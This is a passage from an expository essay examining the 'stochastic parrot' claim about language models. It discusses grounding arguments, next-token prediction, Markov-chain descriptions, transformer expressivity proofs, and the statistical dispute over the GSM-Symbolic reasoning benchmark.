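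Some translation systems learn from texts in two languages without any paired translations. Bender and Koller say that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding, in which case their conclusion would stand. That could be true. But if a critic responds this way to every success, in translation, arithmetic and advice about bears, no performance could count against the critic's claim.

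"Climbing towards NLU" allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if it learned from text together with suitable grounding data, to the extent that the data represented what speakers intended. This claim still stands, and the paper's critics now rely on it. The warnings about people in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also hold up well. The paper predicted that customers would use such models to write term papers, and Gyges mentions students who now do so.

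### A description or a hypothesis

In May 2026, Bender returned to the phrase in *Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, 2026), recalling that she has watched its use on social media since the paper appeared, at first out of linguistic interest. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, from December 2024, she called the phrase a way to make vivid the idea that these systems don't understand. That sounds more like a description than a hypothesis, and a defender might say that descriptions don't need testing.

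A description can be wrong, even though it isn't usually a guess that awaits an experiment. Someone who opens the table machine and reports that it contains a table is describing what they saw, but the report would be false if the machine turned out to contain gears that carry digits. The statement that a language model has no model of the world could also be false. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes that statement about systems whose insides nobody had read through, and infers it from their training.

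Bender and Gebru also treat the lack of understanding as something that tests can reveal. Earlier in the paper, they say that no language understanding takes place when models do well on language tests, and that researchers can show this by removing misleading cues from the test data. Bender and Koller had cited a similar study, which tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on rules of thumb such as shared words, by which "The judge was helped by the clerk" would imply "The judge helped the clerk" because the second sentence uses only words from the first. On a test designed to defeat such rules, BERT did significantly worse than chance. This is good evidence about BERT in 2019. But if a poor result can show that there is no understanding, a good result on an equally careful test must be some evidence of understanding.

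One could still defend the description by choosing what "a model of the world" means. In a weak sense, it is an internal state that tracks how things are and affects what the system writes, and some researchers report finding such states. In a stronger sense, the state must also have an interpretation that links it to the things it is about. Bender and Koller say that a network's internal states lack interpretations, so in this sense nothing inside a text-only model would count until someone showed that text can supply the link. The description then depends on the argument about form and meaning rather than on a separate observation. A speaker can use either sense, but shouldn't defend the description in the weak sense with an argument that supports it only in the stronger one.

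Some of Bender's other remarks are much easier to test. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports on a 2024 lecture in which she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a stock answer at random. Taken literally, this is false, because a chatbot is right more often than the toy. She probably means, as Lisikh does with "by coincidence", that nothing in the process is directed at truth, which is a claim about mechanism.

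In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026), Margaret Mitchell writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a program with fluent output is intelligent. She calls this an error in logic and says that the framing was "designed to name" it. It is an error, since ELIZA was fluent for a few lines at a time without being intelligent. A reader who credits a chatbot with reasoning because its sentences are smooth has no good reason to do so yet, but the chatbot may still reason. So this version of the phrase is a claim about readers only. A participant in the discussion under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that Mitchell describes a goal of the original argument, not something the argument implies. The objection seems fair, because the 2021 sentence describes what a language model is, as well as how people mistake it.

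### Two replies, and what Bender's side can answer

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world. In response to the worry about grounding, they argue that a long causal chain can connect a thing to its representation. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model's internal states. The thing doesn't even have to cause its sign. A drop in air pressure causes both a storm and a barometer's reading, yet the barometer can represent the coming storm. The octopus can predict what people will say about the catapult, so it clearly carries information about it, but they think it is unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult.

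Bender and Koller can answer that a causal connection is not enough for understanding, since even a footprint has one to a foot. They define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, so a state that represents cats would be at most part of it. Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusions are compatible with this answer. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but inconclusive evidence on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Intentions presumably require such dispositions too. So one could give up the claim that language models have no model of the world and keep the claim that they have no communicative intent.

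Their reply to the parrot argument itself is less direct, because they take the argument to be that models don't represent the world since nobody trained them to. They answer that representing the world could help models predict text. That is a good answer to an argument about what training rewards, but the parrot paper's stated reason concerns what the training data contained. Their points about grounding therefore matter more for the paper.

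Gyges, in a more hostile reply, objects to the argument's scope. If "language model" means a system trained only on text prediction, the argument leaves out the leading models, which have trained on images and other data since about 2023. If the term includes those models, the argument goes beyond its own premises. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly says that "stochastic parrot" described models trained only to predict the next token, which are nothing like today's. Gyges adds that systems that learned from paired images and captions existed by 2015, so the argument never covered the whole field.

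Bender could accept part of this, since the 2020 paper allows that photographs can supply some grounding. She could reply that they supply only a little of what her definition requires, because it treats meaning as a relation to what speakers want to convey. A caption paired with a photograph connects words to what is in the picture, but it doesn't record what the photographer wanted from the caption's reader. The studies of children and television also support her reply.

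This answer works less well for reinforcement learning. Gyges points out that developers train models against software tests, proof checkers and people's ratings of answers. The software tests match the partial grounding that Bender and Koller described for Java, and the developers build in the ability to use them. The ratings are a bigger problem for Bender's side, because Bender and Koller list recorded conversations with notes on whether the communication succeeded as a possible source of grounding. A person's judgement that an answer was helpful is close to such a note. Objecting that a rating is a poor record of what the person meant makes the difference a matter of degree.

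Gyges also calls the 2020 argument circular, because it defines meaning as something outside language, observes that the training data is language, and concludes that the data can't teach meaning. This charge is too hasty, because the definition doesn't settle whether patterns in language can reveal something about what lies outside it, and Patel and Pavlick's result bears on that question. Gyges has a stronger objection in asking why anyone should accept the definition. On some theories, a word's meaning consists at least partly in how people use it alongside other words, and a text-only model has plenty of evidence about that. Many people also learn what *habeas corpus* means without ever having been near a prison. Bender and Koller had already objected that such theories ignore the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people.

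Finally, Gyges argues that a text model's workings can't be haphazard, because networks trained separately on text and on images develop similar internal structure. This counts much more against the 2021 sentence than against the 2020 paper. In 2020, Bender and Koller said that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection". The 2021 sentence instead says "without any reference to meaning", which is harder to defend.

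### What kind of claim it is

The three questions from the previous section have fairly definite answers here. Even if language models stopped failing, Bender and Koller's definition would still rule out understanding in a system trained only on text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" already describes a model that does well on tests of understanding as having cheated its way through them. If a model's procedure proved to be general, the claim that it only stitches words together would be wrong, but its words could still be unconnected to anything else. Being made of living tissue wouldn't be enough for understanding either, because the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is alive and intelligent and still doesn't understand.

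So the argument does not rule out understanding in computers generally. Bender and Koller say that a human or a machine must connect words to the world to learn a language, and they think a machine with the right data might manage it. The remark in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that "the machine" has no ability to share thoughts applies only to language models as that paper defines them. Someone who uses "stochastic parrot" to mean that no computer could ever understand is adding a claim that the argument does not contain.

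"Stochastic parrot" is mainly a claim about grounding, with a secondary claim that the model produces text by stitching words together. Either claim could be true without the other. A text-only model might follow strict rules of logic, which would disprove the stitching claim but not the grounding claim. A robot with cameras might use words that refer to things around it and still choose its sentences by crude word associations.

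Neither claim is about reasoning, although people often use the phrase to deny that models reason. Bender does too. WHYY reports her view that these systems don't reason, and *Media*, her list of press appearances, includes a 2025 Swiss radio interview whose headline calls AI a stochastic parrot without the faculty of reasoning. The grounding claim rules out reasoning only with the further premise that nobody can reason with words that aren't connected to anything, which is doubtful. Someone told that every blick is a dax and that Tom has a blick can conclude that Tom has a dax without knowing what a blick is. The conclusion follows whatever "blick" and "dax" mean, and a system that reliably drew such conclusions in the right way would be reasoning in at least that sense. Someone who says "it's a stochastic parrot, so it can't reason" therefore has to defend the extra premise or rely on the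 mechanism claim. The mechanism claim requires evidence about how the particular model works, and what researchers found in BERT in 2019 is weak evidence about a reasoning model in 2026.

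## Arguments from next-word prediction and from architecture

Some critics defend the mechanism claim without examining any particular model. They start from a fact about how developers build or train language models and conclude that nothing inside such a model could be reasoning. If this worked, one argument would cover every model. Critics usually start from the fact that the models predict words, are Markov chains, run on probabilities, or have a fixed number of layers.

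### "It only predicts the next word"

Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a language model adds "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the person has really asked which words are most likely to follow that phrase in a vast body of public text. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in answer to the same question. On this view, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is.

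In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his earlier argument was about where the word "belief" applies naturally, which is to creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water by looking. The word therefore suits a robot with a camera better than a text-only model. He rejects many readers' interpretation that a chatbot is only a next-word predictor and so can't have beliefs. His argument is closer to a claim about grounding, and it leaves open how the model arrives at its words.

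The cruder argument is still common, and it depends on an ambiguity. "It only predicts the next word" is true of a model's output, since each run of the network yields probabilities for one token. It is also true of the objective in pretraining, the quantity that training tries to improve. But the critic needs it to describe the procedure, meaning the computation that the network has learned to carry out. The objective in pretraining is to make this number small:

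$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the tokens of the training text, and $L$ is large when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that come next. The formula does not specify how the network computes its probabilities. If the text contains many sums, a network could reduce $L$ by memorising the common ones or by learning to carry. Learning to carry would also improve its predictions on rare sums, so training somewhat favours a general method, but the network may not learn one.

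Predicting one token at a time is also demanding. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a model that got every next-token probability right would get the probabilities of whole passages right too. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this to imperfect models. It shows that if a test can distinguish a model's next $k$ tokens from real text, the model's next-token error can be reduced. A model that wrote proofs with detectably wrong endings could therefore still improve at next-token prediction. The theorem doesn't show which procedure a good predictor uses, and a perfect imitator of human text would reproduce people's bad arguments along with their good ones.

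In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object that calling LLMs just next-token predictors explains very little. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. For the same reason, it can't explain why one model solves a logic puzzle that another fails.

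Reinforcement learning weakens the slogan further. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, so its prediction can be right or wrong. But when a model tries to solve a mathematics problem and a program scores its answer, there is no existing text to predict. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, even if people rarely write anything like them, so the resulting probabilities no longer estimate how human text would continue. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it isn't a filter on top of an unchanged predictor.

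When a writer for The Argument asked GPT-2, a base model, who was president in 1880, it continued her question with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. A reader of her article replied that chatbots are still next-token predictors, because later training only shifts the probabilities. Chatbots do still output probabilities for the next token, but if training has shifted those probabilities towards correct answers, the model is no longer just writing what people usually write.

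Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but in their view it remains a water displacer because its makers never adapted it for lubrication. Since developers adapt language models to answer questions, answering questions has become part of what the models are for. This is a good reply to "just a next-word predictor" as a claim about purpose. It doesn't refute the claim about mechanism, because training that checks only final answers rewards a memorised answer as much as a derived one.

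### The Markov argument

Højer's argument starts from a more precise description. A *Markov chain* is a system that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because a player's next square depends on the current square and the die, and it doesn't matter how the player got there. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. A language model is such a rule:

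$$\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text in the context window, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the outputs are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The kernel becomes a chain when the whole text in the window is treated as the state. The program draws a token and adds it to the text to form the next state. Once the window is full, the earliest token is dropped each time a new one is added.

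Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any model that generates text token by token from a limited window can be described as a Markov chain, whatever its inner design. Their example is a model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, so a 14 by 14 grid of probabilities describes everything it can do. They trained it on a string of 40 digits in which each new digit depended on whether the previous three had an even sum.

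For larger models the number of states grows very quickly. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $k$ tokens, there are about $V^k$ states. Taking $V$ = 50,000 and $k$ = 2,000, which is roughly the size of GPT-3:

$$50{,}000^{2{,}000} = 10^{\,2{,}000 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{9{,}398}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could store a table with an entry for each state. GPT-3 was trained on only about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, according to Zekri and colleagues, so it must produce probabilities for almost all of these states even though they never appeared in its training data.

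Most of these states are gibberish, but even a table of only the sensible texts would be too large to store. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of valid texts by replacing $V$, for every token after the first, with the much smaller number of tokens that could sensibly come next. Even with only two such choices each time, there would be about $10^{606}$ texts of 2,000 tokens. So a language model can't be a complete stored table, though it could still use crude rules to fill the gaps between memorised examples.

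Manheim and Højer mean different things by "Markov chain", so *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* only appears to contradict all this. In that post, Manheim says that language models are not Markovian and that even GPT-2 had internal states that no Markov process could describe. He is using "Markov chain" for a table of how often one token follows another. Such a model might make "account" likely after "bank" whether the passage is about money or rivers. Language models don't work this way, and Højer doesn't claim they do. His states are whole contexts, so everything earlier in the window can affect the next token. HLRS's *Transformers as Markov processes* explains that the same model is a first-order chain if its states are contexts and a chain of order $k$ if its states are single tokens. Rich internal representations are also compatible with the mathematical definition, which concerns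 only the probabilities of moving between states.

Højer uses the description to explain why a model's text can look reasoned without any guarantee that it is logically consistent. Training fits the model to regularities in its data, and nothing forces the model to treat two logically equivalent contexts alike. He thinks that "reasoning" hides this, because the word brings in associations from philosophy and psychology, and that "inference" in the statistician's sense would be clearer. He also proposes two measures that would make studies of consistency easier to compare. One measures how much the model's probabilities change when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic:

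$$d_{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $t(x)$ is the reworded problem, which might give the same premises in a different order. The distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. The other measure applies when $y$ follows from $x$ by a logical rule:

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

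A perfectly consistent model would have $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$.

A low $\varepsilon$ means little without a low $\delta$, because a model that ignored its input and always gave the same probabilities would have $\varepsilon = 0$. Several conclusions also usually follow from the same premises. If the library closes at six today, it also closes before seven, and the model can't give both conclusions a probability close to 1. So $\delta$ makes sense only if the prompt asks for one particular conclusion.

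The main weakness of the argument is that being a Markov chain doesn't rule out reasoning. The chip machine is a Markov chain too. Once someone has entered two numbers, its present state determines its next state with a probability of 1. A program that proves theorems by explicit logical rules on a computer with finite memory is also a Markov chain. If such a program counts as logical, the Markov property can't disqualify a language model.

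The remaining premise, that training doesn't enforce logic, is true and is a good reason to check a model's conclusions. But a model can learn something its training doesn't enforce, just as a child can learn to carry in addition from worked examples. Højer calls the consistency that models do show a statistical artefact of their data, which may describe where the consistency came from but not what the network now does.

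Højer says that even good results on his measures would show only how stable the kernel is. He contrasts statistical regularities with "explicit logical mechanisms", so presumably such a mechanism would satisfy him. Researchers would have to trace a network's computations to find out whether it contains one, because the Markov description doesn't show this.

### Block's machine

Two machines could even have the same kernel and work in completely different ways. For example, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a talking version of the table machine. Programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. For an hour its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as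 a toaster and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. His argument doesn't require that anyone could build the machine, which is impossible for the same reason that nobody could store $10^{9{,}398}$ contexts. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly, and a definition has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too. A defender of that definition can consistently insist that the machine is intelligent, though that's hard to believe of something that only searches a list.

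A second hypothetical machine works out the same replies by general rules. No remark made within the hour could distinguish the two machines, so if only the second one reasons, the difference must lie in how they work. Their methods also lead to different expectations beyond the hour, when the list has run out but the rules may still apply. Nobody can test a real language model on every possible context, so its procedure affects how far one should trust it on untested contexts.

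The other side can also argue from the table's size. No complete table would fit in a model, so a model that does well on a wide range of new problems must use something more compact. That could be a general procedure, but it could also be a large collection of shallow heuristics.

### Probable words and best explanations

Luciano Floridi and three colleagues base a similar argument on randomness. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* they discuss *abduction*, inference from an effect to a cause that would explain it. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained. *Inference to the best explanation* adds a comparison between possible explanations. If a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a burglary explains the evidence better than a friend borrowing the laptop and leaving through the window, especially if the lock is broken.

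Floridi and colleagues think that language models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to reason. In their example, a model is asked why a car might not start on a cold morning. Its answer might list a weak battery and thickened oil, then give the battery as the most likely cause "based on your description". They regard this last remark as a conversational habit learned from the training data. The remark fits badly here, since the question contains hardly any description. But they made up the answer as an illustration, so it can't count as evidence.

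The randomness matters less than they suggest, because a program can always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. They reply that the process is still effectively stochastic, because training starts from random weights and captures frequencies in text. But a process with a random history can still follow a fixed rule. They also say that probabilistic programs for medical diagnosis effectively infer the best explanation by finding the most probable one, so even by their own account, a system can use probability to infer the best explanation.

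Their main argument is that language models propose explanations but don't test them. In Hans Reichenbach's terms, they say, models discover hypotheses but don't justify them. This is plausible for a model that has no access to the world, but comparing explanations with the evidence already in the prompt is a kind of testing that needs no such access. In another of their invented examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee, and the model's explanation is that he slipped. If the user adds that Bob is diabetic and hasn't eaten all day, a system that weighs explanations should now treat fainting as more likely, unlike one that repeats the most common story about spilt coffee.

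Floridi and colleagues consider five objections. One is that models infer nothing, so the comparison with abduction is too generous. They answer that the comparison is only an analogy, based on how closely the output resembles human explanations. Another objection is that models lack causal knowledge. They reply that text contains a great deal of causal knowledge, and that models instead lack the bodily experience to back it up, which brings their position nearer to a grounding claim.

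Another objection to the claim that language models only mimic reasoning is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. Defenders of the claim answer that the models may have seen similar problems in training. That is possible, but it needs checking for each test.

They respond to the objection that many outputs are incoherent by arguing that better models are more coherent, and that successive GPT models added nothing extraordinary apart from scale and more varied data. This account leaves out reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

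The remaining objection is that other kinds of language model might do better. They limit their claim to models that complete text token by token, including reasoning models, which write their hidden working the same way. They add that if future models included an "abduction engine", this would only support their point. That would be true if developers attached the engine as a separate program. But if a network had learned to compare explanations using its own weights, while still writing one token at a time, their claim about that network would be false.

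### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The best arguments from architecture are mathematical proofs. A language model is usually a *transformer*, a network of stacked layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, so a single run of the network allows only a limited number of steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

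Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, without intermediate steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Roughly, these are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the circuits can get wider as the input grows and their parts can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Addition is one of them, because a wide enough circuit can work out all the carries at once. But most experts think that some simple-sounding problems lie outside the class, such as following a long shuffle of five cups to say where each cup ends up, or finding out whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets.

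This does support a mechanism claim about a single run. If a transformer gives the final order of the cups straight away, and the usual conjectures in complexity theory are correct, its method can't work for shuffles of every length, however well it was trained. But the result doesn't establish the length at which the method will fail, and a large network might handle every shuffle that anyone is likely to try.

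Writing intermediate steps expands what the model can compute, because after each swap it can write down the new order of the cups, read it back and apply the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal show how the gain depends on the number of steps relative to the input length $n$.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most what a computer with about $\log n$ units of memory can solve, which probably excludes the street problem |
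| About $n$ | Any process with a fixed, finite number of states, such as the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

For the street problem, about $n^2$ steps are enough. The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token that the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find out what is on a square of the tape, the transformer looks back through its own text for the relevant record. In general, if $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with $t(n)$ steps:

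$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

A transformer that writes $t(n)$ steps can do at least what a Turing machine does in about $t(n)$ steps, and no more than a Turing machine can do with about $t(n) + \log n$ squares of tape. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine. Transformers can also get extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly before they produce any text, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses.

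The argument that language models can't reason because their depth is fixed therefore fails for models that write out their steps. The proofs establish that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but they don't show that training finds those weights or that the models do reason. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

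The same kind of model can be a finite Markov chain under one set of assumptions and imitate any Turing machine under another. The Turing machine results let the text grow without limit, and the numbers inside the network become more precise as it grows. A real model has a limited window, so it has finitely many states. A laptop also has finitely many states, and it can still run a general method for addition.

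## Testing "pattern matching, not reasoning" by changing the problem

Arguments from architecture don't show which procedure a particular model has learned. One way to look for evidence is to change a problem's surface details, such as names and objects, while keeping its logic, and see whether the model still solves it. A child who can work out how many apples Anna has left should also be able to solve the same problem about Omar's plums, but a model that had only learned to recognise the apple problem might fail.

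A drop in accuracy shows that the model is less reliable under the changed conditions. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because the table machine and the slipping machine both do worse with longer numbers, and only the kinds of errors they make distinguish them.

To infer that a model uses a shallow heuristic, one therefore has to check that the heuristic predicts which problems the model gets wrong and, ideally, which wrong answers it gives. One also has to rule out other explanations. The changed problem may be harder or ambiguous, the model may have set it up correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake, or the difference may be due to chance. All of these explanations came up in the dispute over the best-known experiment of this kind.

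### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's test problems into templates. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a new tube of bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys, and the model must work out how many balls were in the tube. The template keeps the story, replaces the names and numbers with variables, and adds conditions to ensure that the answer is a whole number.

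GSM-Symbolic filled in each template 50 times, giving 5,000 problems, or 50 tests of 100 problems each. It tested 25 models. Of these, 21 were small models from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families, whose weights anyone can download. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for a step-by-step solution. The models were set to always pick the most probable token, except for the two o1 models, whose settings couldn't be controlled.

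Scores varied from one test to another. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst of the 50 scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and for Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Most models also averaged lower than they had on the original 100 problems. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, the average stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered it, and changing both lowered it further.

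They also made the problems longer by adding conditions, such as further price changes in a question about the cost of a phone call. Accuracy fell steeply for the small models but not for o1-preview, which scored 92.7% on the basic version and 94.0% with two extra conditions.

The largest effect came from a version called GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. It adds a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

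| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues state their conclusion with varying strength. In their summary, they hypothesize that current language models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. At the end, they write that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning". People who cite the paper as proof that models can't reason leave out both qualifications.

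They define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to reach a new goal, and they compare their distinction between reasoning and pattern matching to the Chinese room argument. But their claim is about mechanism, not substrate. They call for research into AI systems that can reason formally, which would make little sense if they thought no computer could.

### How much of it is chance

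Mirzadeh and colleagues found it noteworthy that scores varied at all, since the steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that anyone should expect this. Suppose that a model has a probability $p$ of getting each of $N$ problems right, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its number of right answers is then:

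$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With 100 problems and a 0.9 probability of solving each one, the standard deviation of the number solved is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$. So about a third of tests would give a score more than three points away from 90%, even with no change in the model or the difficulty of the problems.

The model always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer each time it sees the same problem. Its score can still vary by chance, depending on which names and numbers go into the template. For example, a model might fail on a problem only when the numbers require an awkward carry, and some sets of 100 problems will contain more of those than others.

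Three points is also a maximum. If the model has a different probability $p_t$ for each template $t$, the variance is:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t(1-p_t) \;\le\; N\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_t$. A model that always solved 90 of the templates and never solved the other ten would score exactly 90% every time. The measured variation falls between these extremes. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1%, for which the formula with equal probabilities gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the actual figure was 3.0.

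The formula also explains why scores varied more on the longer problems. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so a model's scores will vary more as its accuracy falls from 82% towards 50%. The lower accuracy is therefore enough to explain the extra variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign that matching patterns gets harder as problems get longer.

The drop in average accuracy is a separate matter. It is uncertain mainly because a model's score on the original problems comes from only 100 answers, while its average on the new ones comes from 5,000. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the original problems right. By the standard method that Ivanova and colleagues use, this is compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes its 82.1% average on the new problems.

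Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately in this way and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and one of the Mistral models did significantly worse on the new problems, and Llama3-8b did significantly better, scoring 74.6% on them and 61% on the originals. The results for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b are doubtful, because the original paper lists the same new score for each model as for its instruction-trained version, which suggests a copying error.

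Still, most of the changes were in the same direction, which would be unlikely if they were all due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues tested this on seven models from different families, so that closely related ones wouldn't count twice, and found weak evidence of an overall decline. A difference this big would arise by chance about 5% of the time when they used the largest model in each family, and about 8% when they used the smallest.

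In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so a reasoner should get every version of a given template right or every version wrong. They show that Gemma2-9b sometimes solves an original problem but fails when only the names change.

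This is a good point about consistency. Since the numbers stay the same, harder arithmetic can't explain the failures, and a system that applied one procedure regardless of names wouldn't behave this way. But variation from problem to problem doesn't show that the average drop is real, and there was hardly any drop when only the names changed.

### Larger numbers

Some of the remaining drop may come from arithmetic. In the toy problem, the template draws the numbers of blocks, animals and rings from between 5 and 100, and the total from between 100 and 500. The original total was 62, so the template can't produce the original problem, and its versions usually involve larger sums.

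Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in plain addition and used the results to estimate the effect. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would complete all three calculations in the toy problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. However, they made these estimates for only one of the 100 templates and had to guess whether the others were similar.

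Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic and thought it unimportant. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the new problems. But small differences add up over several steps. If a solution contains four equations, the chance that all are right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about two of the eight points this model lost.

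In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, published in May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez tried to separate these effects by running 20 of the original open models again. Unlike Ivanova and colleagues, they had the result for every problem, so they could compare each original with its own 50 variants. This more sensitive test found a significant change for eight of the 20 models, when chance alone would produce about one at a 5% threshold. The effect is probably real for several models, but it isn't the general failing that the original paper suggested.

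They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They could no longer tell it from chance in those models, though this doesn't prove that it had vanished.

Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models failed. Phi-2 still lost accuracy when it wrote out its answers in words, but not when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer. This suggests that it could set up the problems but struggled with the arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved with a format that first listed the known quantities, perhaps because it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9b and the mathematics model Mathstral lost accuracy only with the original prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain the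 drop. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could think of was that these two models were repeating learned patterns.

So the claim of pattern matching may be right for two of these 20 models and wrong for others that showed the same kind of drop. Even for those two it is tentative, because a change of format can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to memorised problems. The 20 models are also old and small, with fewer than 30 billion weights each, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

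### Irrelevant sentences

The statistical objections don't apply to the results on problems containing irrelevant sentences. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on those problems, and they consider this the paper's most interesting result for the argument about reasoning.

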